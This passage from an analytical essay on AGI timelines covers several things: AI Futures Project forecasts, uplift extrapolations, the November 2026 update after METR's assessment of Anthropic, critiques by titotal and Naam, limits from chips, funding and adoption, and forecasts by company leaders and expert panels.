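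Much also depends on how large the experiments have to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, they can run many experiments on a fixed stock of chips. But Davidson notes that some algorithms may show their value only at a new scale of training. Progress would then have to wait for bigger training runs, however many AI researchers a company had. METR did not find a bottleneck for the coming year, but Davidson thinks this is only weak evidence against that possibility.

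Over a longer period, the supply of chips could also grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI automates all software research and only 5% of tasks in other sectors. Growth could therefore become explosive even if the software feedback loop were too weak to cause this alone. But six years is a slow takeoff by the standards of *AI 2027*, and this process would not by itself produce AGI by 2028.

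Older models of this kind have a mixed record on dates. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model predicted AGI in 2040 with his original settings. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and updating the model moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from Epoch AI, gives 2034. Both models estimate how much computing power AGI needs by comparison with the human brain, which adds a large uncertainty before any feedback loop begins.

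### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project divides its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Model, into three stages, though the same formulas apply throughout.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The December version extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length that would indicate an Automated Coder, then adjusted for changes in chips, staff and help from AI itself. The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Its length depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The third stage is the intelligence explosion, in which AI does all the research until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

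In the third stage, coding matters less and less because chips limit experiments. The fastest takeoffs in the model therefore come from taste. An AI with better taste gets more from each experiment, so it can build a successor with even better taste. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding good ideas, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no extra chips or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". The requirement that taste improve fast enough is another version of the condition that r must exceed 1, with the quality of researchers in place of their number.

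The simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to an explosion that stalls until the company gets more compute. In December, Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 43% chance that it would do so within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% by judgment, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Kokotajlo considered the model the best of its kind, but trusted it less on the speed of takeoff than on dates.

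### A version simple enough to do by hand

By August 2026 the team preferred to extrapolate coding uplift rather than the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also published a short version of the uplift method that needs only three numbers.

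The method tracks uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo's best guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (2^4.25 ≈ 19). At five months each, that is a little over 21 months, so uplift would reach 20 in May 2028.

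| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Doublings | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | 4.25 | June 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 4.95 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 6.6 | May 2029 |

The doubling time is the most important number in the calculation, and it rests on doubtful survey data and personal judgment. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months if taken literally. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly out of respect for the intuitions of his colleagues Lifland and Greenblatt.

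The threshold matters much less. In the full model's median case it is 32, which delays the Automated Coder by less than four months. The last row uses 1.2, the top of the 1.04 to 1.2 range that METR found in its most recent trial with developers, although METR thought those figures were too low.

The full model gave Kokotajlo an earlier date than this simple version, partly because it lets AI speed up the trend that the simple version holds constant. The team also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo got similar dates from uplift, revenue and the time horizon, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But he chose the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters would be.

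### How the dates moved

The December 2025 model forecast later dates mostly because it better captured how AI speeds up research, not because of new evidence. Over the next eleven months, new evidence reversed most of that delay.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
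| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 | Automated Coder in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project gives two main reasons for the April change. First, METR's new tasks and the latest models led both forecasters to shorten their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Second, Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that second change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

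The ranges around the medians are very wide. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029 and an interval from January 2027 to January 2050. Kokotajlo's interval was far narrower and ended in April 2030.

The change in the November row is bigger than it looks, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is a later milestone than an Automated Coder. In August, Kokotajlo had given the researcher milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and he expected it sooner than anyone else in the group.

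### The November update

METR's assessment of Anthropic caused most of that change. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even in Kokotajlo's model from less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%. That speed-up was also about five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*, which the same team had judged in August to be running faster than reality.

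All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, though the team itself is calling for a pause.

The team used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
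|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
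| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The extrapolations of taste, reported uplift and automation levels all leave out further acceleration from AI, so their dates could be too late. But staff may have overestimated the speed-up in their reports, which would make the mid-2028 date too early. The date from uplift per index point is December if the staff's reports are accurate, and July if the whole speed-up came in the past year.

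Several of these methods depend on METR's assessment or on reports from Anthropic's own staff, so the six are not independent evidence. If 1.7 is too high, many of the dates will be too early. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were only 1.3 times normal. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.24 times normal. If the overall pace is 1.9 times normal but AI caused only 44% of the increase, the share Tadepalli attributes to it, the figure is 1.4.

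This matters most for the date of February 2027. Lifland and colleagues got that date from their existing model, which simulates many possible futures with different settings. They discarded every run that did not reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of runs remained, and these had some of the most aggressive settings. Matching a speed-up of 1.4 instead would have kept more of the moderate runs. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

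A result that was so unlikely under a model is also a reason to doubt the model. The team explored several explanations for its mistake but reached no strong conclusions. It published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably not ones that would overturn the main findings. METR's report is a good reason to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher sooner than previously thought, but it is weaker evidence that one will arrive in any particular month.

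Others who accepted the evidence shifted their views less. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, but he thought some people were wrongly treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case.

### titotal's critique of the original model

In June 2025, the writer and computational physicist titotal criticized the team's methods in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which examined the code behind the scenario's original forecast of a superhuman coder.

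One version of the forecast assumed that each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take 4.05 and about 3.65 months, and infinitely many doublings would take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The time horizon becomes infinite within four years, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. The forecasters had given this curve a probability of about 40%, and at first had included no uncertainty about the 10% figure.

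titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The rest of the forecast had problems too. The write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, but the simulation never used the result. It used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. And a graph that the team had shared widely did not come from the model at all.

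titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted almost perfectly, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With so little data, the choice of curve determines most of the forecast, and titotal argued that the team had given very little reason for its choice.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes and promised to fix most of them. He maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. He also said that no better forecast existed and challenged critics to produce one. He first wrote that the corrections would not move the team's median much, but later changed this to say they plausibly could. A revised model had medians of 2029 and 2030 and still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

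Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought that much of the dispute was about how closely a forecast's calculations and graphs need to match past data, and that titotal sometimes demanded too much. That may be fair for some details, but not for titotal's main objection, that a curve that reaches infinity from almost any starting point is little help in predicting when something will happen. The team's later work supports this objection. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues listed disagreement over this kind of curve among the "huge weaknesses" of the time horizon method, and preferred uplift partly because the shape of its curve matters less.

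titotal didn't offer a rival forecast. The critique shows that the original model was poor evidence for 2027, which is different from showing that 2027 was wrong. titotal was also confident that an explosion driven by software alone would not work, but the critique examined only the dates for a superhuman coder and made no case on that point.

### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He accepts that the loop already exists, and he still expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology.

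Smith (2026) summarises the reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability speeds up research less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and chips. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. In a later post he argued that large groups of AI agents achieve less than many people believe. If so, a company would gain less from running thousands of copies of a model than the simple equation implies.

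The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view by a different argument. Smith reports that they found AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending. Their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, also expects self-improvement without a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he forecast a year or more of rapid progress as AI makes research easier, but thought it a mistake to conclude that models can then keep accelerating progress on their own.

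Naam published in September, six weeks before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so his observation that nothing was accelerating is probably out of date, at least for one company. The argument that ideas get harder to find is still important, but it doesn't settle the matter alone. When r is 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the last, but the loop still accelerates because the workforce doubles each time.

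Measurements of the current loop may also understate how strong it will become. When AI gives little help, even a large improvement in AI adds little to the company's total research labour. If uplift is 1.1 and AI's contribution doubles, uplift rises to 1.2, a gain of 9%. At an uplift of 10, the same doubling raises it to 19, a gain of 90%. An estimate based on a period when people did most of the work has to correct for this. A tenfold correction could close most or all of the gap that Naam describes, though it would not remove a bottleneck in chips.

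Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, makes the opposite case, also summarised by Smith. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because people can check the results and give models thousands of rounds of practice. He thinks it also contains many easy gains for a researcher who never tires and can combine ideas from neighbouring fields. He expects algorithmic progress to become radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers.

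The comparison fits the parts of AI research that a computer can score with little computing power. But testing an idea about training a large model may take weeks and thousands of chips, whereas checking a proof takes very little time or hardware. Patel's argument is most convincing if most of the remaining progress can come from experiments that need little computing power, and the argument about substitution depends on the same condition.

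### Which assumptions make the difference

Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff and those who expect a slow one can agree about everything that has happened so far. They differ mainly on what happens when AI labour grows a hundredfold and the supply of chips does not. In the table above, research effort then rises about fivefold if σ is 0.8 and thirtyfold if σ is 2. No company has yet had that much more AI labour without more chips, so the evidence for either value of σ is indirect.

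They may also disagree about research taste. If AI becomes as good at choosing experiments as it already is at writing code, a company can get much more research out of the chips it has. If taste improves slowly, the company will have plenty of AI programmers but too few good ideas for them to test. This is why the AI Futures Project made taste central to its model, and why the first extrapolation in its November update is of taste rather than coding.

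If AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast, the Superhuman AI Researcher is probably close, and the final loop would start from a high speed. If the true figure is 1.2 or 1.3, it is further off, and each of the links is probably weaker too. Mowshowitz points out that small changes in how fast an exponential process accelerates can greatly change when something happens. In the table of uplift dates, for example, doubling times of 3.5 and 8 months give dates a year and a half apart.

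The November forecasts also imply a short gap between AI that can do AI research and AI that can do nearly everything. The forecasters give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so they must think it could follow a Superhuman AI Researcher within months. An accelerating loop would make that easier but isn't necessary. If a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2027 and made progress several times faster at first, 2028 could still bring several years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace, even if the loop then faded. Whether that would be enough for AGI depends on how far skill at AI research carries over to other kinds of work.

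## Limits from data, chips, money and slow adoption

An AI system that does AI research better than any person would still have to become good at everything else before it counted as AGI, and it would change little until people used it. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every mental task, and that those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Shortages of data, chips or money could delay AGI even after AI research no longer needed people. Slow adoption mainly delays the transformation of the world, though it can also limit the revenue and data that AI companies need to build AGI.

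### Whether skill at AI research carries over

The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI as another research problem. Tadepalli points out that people who expect AGI later usually dispute this assumption. He argues that METR's assessment of Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds, because it concerned the automation of AI research. He is largely right, though a company that does research twice as fast also gets twice as many attempts at making its models good at other things.

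AI progress may stall because it is hard to get good at most things without doing them and finding out what went wrong. AI models get that practice in programming, but not in running a hospital ward or negotiating a merger, and AI companies have few records of how people do such work. An automated researcher might become very good at training models to write fast code but still lack the data to train one to manage a ward well.

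Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how optimists answer this. In their account, the automated researcher finds a better learning algorithm, and the AI then learns new fields mostly from synthetic data, meaning examples that AI generates. It needs only a little human data or real-world use to confirm that the learning worked, and could reach superhuman abilities within months. People learn from far less data than current models do, so such an algorithm may well exist. But the optimists also say that synthetic data are easiest to make for software research, so success there would be a poor guide to how quickly AI would advance in other fields.

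Amodei thinks skills are already carrying over. In Patel's early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared the present with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same path as companies extend it from mathematics competitions to code and then many other tasks. His one "fundamental uncertainty" was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

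Patel replied that this emphasis on verification suggested doubt about whether the models can generalise, since people get better at both kinds of work. He also asked why companies were paying for training exercises in specific office programs if models could learn on the job. Amodei answered that the exercises are meant to provide variety, not to cover every skill. A weakness in the comparison with GPT-2 is that the web already contained a vast record of human writing, but no comparable record exists of people doing their jobs, so companies have to buy or build that variety.

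Lambert wrote in 2026 that it was unclear which tasks models would master that year beyond coding and operating a computer by typed commands. Mathematics has since become the most striking addition, and computers can check mathematical work too.

### A test of open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, chips for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers.

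The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions similar to the authors' own, then abandoned them after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers caught many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents added caveats and continued the same research. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their credit unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

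Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped lead the study, are well-known sceptics of explosive AI progress. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they acknowledge that their scepticism could influence how they do the research. Stronger models have come out since, but Epoch AI found similar faults in them when it tested them on real work in November, including a tendency to stick with first attempts.

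The test is also relevant to the optimists' reply, because an AI agent that uses synthetic data to train models in new fields has to notice when the data are too poor to support a conclusion, and these agents didn't. If the weakness lasts, it will delay the automation of AI research as well as AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could still speed up progress on narrow, easily scored goals such as efficiency, but doubt that this progress would become explosive.

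### Experiments that take real time

Kapoor and Narayanan also cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. Suppose AI makes 80% of a project a hundred times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The project then takes 0.8% + 20% = 20.8% of the original time, so it is less than five times as fast.

Physical experiments are likely to be among the slow parts. A million copies of an AI can run a million simulations at once, but they can't finish a three-month field trial in a week. If the AI needed each trial's result before designing the next, it could complete only four rounds in 2028. It could run thousands of trials in parallel in each round, so this limit is most serious where every step depends on the last.

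Slow experiments don't always delay AGI, however. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. The paper treats the trials as a problem to work on, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations. Slow trials would delay cures without delaying AGI, because human drug designers have to wait for the same trials. An AI could match the best of them in 2028 before any of its drugs had reached a patient. Slow experiments delay AGI only in fields where AI can't reach an expert's level without first learning from its own results.

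### Chips and power

The amount of computing power the world adds each quarter is still growing quickly, but less quickly than before. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia, the largest maker, had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

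The table combines this with other estimates from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, its data on the largest data centres and its summary of training trends. The last column shows what would happen if each rate continued for two years.

| Measure | Growth in a year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity added each quarter | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Total computing capacity | 2.6 times | 7 times |
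| Largest single data centre | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 times | 16 times |
| Total capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 times | 21 times |
| Computing power used to train a frontier language model (trend since 2020) | 5 times | 25 times |

Training runs have been growing about twice as fast as the total supply of chips, so the largest run's share of the world's computing power nearly doubles each year. That can't continue forever, but it probably could through 2028, because a single run still uses a small part of the total.

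Capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power, largely because newer chips are better suited to that work, though Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. The added capacity helps supply the millions of copies that make up the "country" in Amodei's phrase, and it allows more agents to work on automated research.

AI companies need the same chips for research and for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concludes that a shortage is probably near, especially for agents that work with very long texts. This conclusion is based on a hypothetical exercise in which one leading open model runs on every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chip, about 40% of the world's supply. A shortage would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. It would also make research more expensive, because companies would give up more sales revenue for each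 chip they used for experiments.

Manufacturing limits how quickly the supply of AI chips can grow. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors. Even so, Broadcom, which makes AI chips called TPUs, doubled its quarterly shipments of computing power from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching the equivalent of two million H100s.

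Electricity has not stopped the expansion either. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to the consumption of New York state. But Epoch AI put the cost of one large site, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, at about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts. Chips and power therefore limit how fast AGI can be built, but on current trends they still allow a fast pace. They are a serious obstacle mainly to forecasts that need computing power to grow much faster than it does now.

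### Money

Investors became much more nervous in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, 2026). Reuters reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, 2026).

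When share prices fall, companies keep the chips they already have, but raising new money becomes more expensive. That matters more than it did a few years ago. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same rate.

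In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If that rate grew fourfold each year for two more years, it would reach about $640 billion by late 2028, and customers or investors would have to supply the money. If it only doubled each year, it would reach about $160 billion.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much research would slow. If experiments got the same share of spending in both cases, Anthropic would have half the planned research compute after one year and a quarter after two. Its software would then improve at 73% of the planned speed after one year (0.5^0.45) and 54% after two (0.25^0.45). Anthropic would also have to train smaller models, which would slow progress further.

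A funding squeeze that began now would therefore have most of its effect in 2028, partly because companies have already paid for many of the chips they will use in 2027. It would barely change a forecast of AGI in mid-2027, but could easily push a forecast of late 2028 into 2029 or later. Poorer companies would be affected more, since richer ones could buy the chips they cancelled. Epoch AI's spending figures end in September, before the worst of the sell-off, so they can't show whether any company has cut its training budget since then.

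### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which had large effects. They distinguish four stages: inventing new methods, building products, deciding to use those products, and spreading their use through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on its speed, and they expect transformative effects to take decades, which they present as the median outcome. They also reject fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent.

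Narayanan now allows more room for an exception. In 2025, he said in remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly that he did not expect recursive self-improvement to break the pattern. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he was defending the framework as correct unless a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. He still thought that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

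In September, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI leads. He warned against confusing the automation of tasks with faster progress. He argued that people can hand AI the tasks they understand well enough to specify, but remain essential for the work between those tasks. He pointed to software teams that have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and deliver new software only moderately faster. He also worried that researchers who rely on similar models will have similar ideas, so each will produce more without science as a whole speeding up.

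### More code, but fewer extra releases

There is now good evidence for part of this argument. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI privately. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The gain shrank at each later stage of the work.

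| Output | Level with all three kinds of tool (1 = without AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. Releases of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data don't show which.

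The study estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that comes after it, such as reviewing code. In the standard formula with equal weights, unlimited AI output would then raise the result of one such stage by only 26%. The estimate applies when people still do the reviewing. AI that could review and release software as well as the best engineers would remove the bottleneck, so the finding is strong evidence about the effects of current tools but weak evidence about the effects of AGI. The study also leaves out most software that companies build for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly, so a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one release.

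### Would AGI spread faster than earlier technologies?

Patel thinks people sometimes blame slow adoption when the problem is that the models can't do the work. He argued to Amodei that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI worker could read a company's entire message history in minutes, share what it learned with every other copy, and be a copy of a model the company had already vetted. If businesses still hesitate, perhaps the AI can't yet replace the person.

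Amodei agreed that AI would spread much faster than earlier technologies, but insisted that adoption would not be "infinitely fast". Even a coding tool that an individual can start using at once must pass legal, security and compliance checks at a large company, which may therefore adopt it many months after a start-up does.

Patel's argument is a good reason not to expect AGI to spread as slowly as electricity did, because AGI would need less new equipment and less retraining of staff. But some of the delay comes from rules and other people. Kapoor and colleagues mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and a more capable car would not necessarily overcome it.

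Some effects of AI would not depend on other organisations adopting it. Recursive self-improvement happens inside an AI company, so slow adoption in hospitals and law firms does not directly slow it. Misuse is also quick, because an attacker can cause harm without the slow changes that an organisation needs to make to adopt AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in AI as Normal Technology. Their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, but they base their hopes for safety on better defences.

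Slow adoption could still delay AGI indirectly. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that widespread use justifies the cost of training and produces data for improving models. A lack of revenue has not slowed progress much so far. Amodei says Anthropic's revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Data from fields other than software may be harder to get, because a hospital that pays to use a model may not let the AI company learn from its patients' outcomes.

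## What company leaders, expert panels and forecasters expect

Forecasts of AGI made in 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Most heads of the leading AI companies expect it within about three years, while in the spring the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050. Several individual forecasters moved their dates much earlier after METR's November report on Anthropic, but one well-informed sceptic still expects full automation around 2040.

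### Company leaders

Amodei treats his own dates as hunches. He has summarised the forecast in his October 2024 essay as 2026, "maybe 2027", and said he could be off by a year or two. In 2025 Anthropic officially predicted powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research proposed judging that prediction clearly false if AI obviously meets none of Redwood's tests for powerful AI by the start of July 2027. Redwood expected the prediction to fail, but it reached that view before METR's assessment.

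Amodei gave a fuller forecast in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*. He was 90% confident of a country of geniuses within ten years. He split the other 10% evenly between disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories, and his doubt about work that is hard to verify. He also had a 50/50 hunch that it would take one to two years, "maybe more like one to three". Three years from the interview is February 2029, so this implies roughly even odds, or slightly less, by the end of 2028.

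Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more chips if its chief executive believed this. Amodei replied that a company needs one or two years to build or reserve a data centre, so it must guess its future revenue. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold annually, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could in theory commit to spending that much on computing. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. He said the timing of AGI posed the same risk, because a company that ordered $10 trillion of computing power starting in mid-2027 would go bankrupt if the country of geniuses came in mid-2028. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, compares this caution with rivals' plans for 2026, when Amazon intended to spend $200 billion and Alphabet up to $185 billion.

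Amodei gave mid-2028 as an example, not as a new forecast. His remark shows why a company's spending reveals little about what its leader believes. If Amodei thought mid-2027 and mid-2028 equally likely, the giant order would have an even chance of destroying Anthropic, and he would refuse it however much money the other outcome would bring. Patel objected that someone who thought trillions of dollars in revenue were ten years away would be just as cautious. Amodei answered that he found it hard to imagine AI revenue not reaching the trillions by 2030. Even in the slow case he described, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028.

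Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI sooner than he did earlier in 2026. In April he thought it very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take a year, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) in the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). In October he told the Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

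Hassabis's June range ran from mid-2029 to mid-2031, and his October range runs from October 2028 to October 2029. The early end is now about eight months earlier, and the late end about 20 months earlier. Only the first ten weeks of the new range fall before the end of 2028, so his forecast gives limited support to AGI within two years.

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. According to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), he thinks it will have to reason consistently and propose original ideas in ways current models don't. The Paper reports that he moved his date for AGI partly because of progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs. This progress is fairly weak evidence about AGI, because Isomorphic was still preparing its first application for a human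 trial.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it might fail to meet these goals. OpenAI announced the intern on schedule, although its agents still often needed help. Because OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met its targets, it might announce something in March 2028 that is well short of a Superhuman AI Researcher. Even if it had a real one by then, only nine months would remain before the end of 2028 for the system's skill to spread to other kinds of work.

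### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Under its definition, AGI must be affordable, on sale and recognised by most of the panel. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Asked to assume that it would, experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance, and their median date was 2047 on the same assumption.

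These dates leave out the futures in which AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 80% to account for those futures gives a rough overall forecast of a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance passes 50% in about 2057. It must be far below 20% for the end of 2028.

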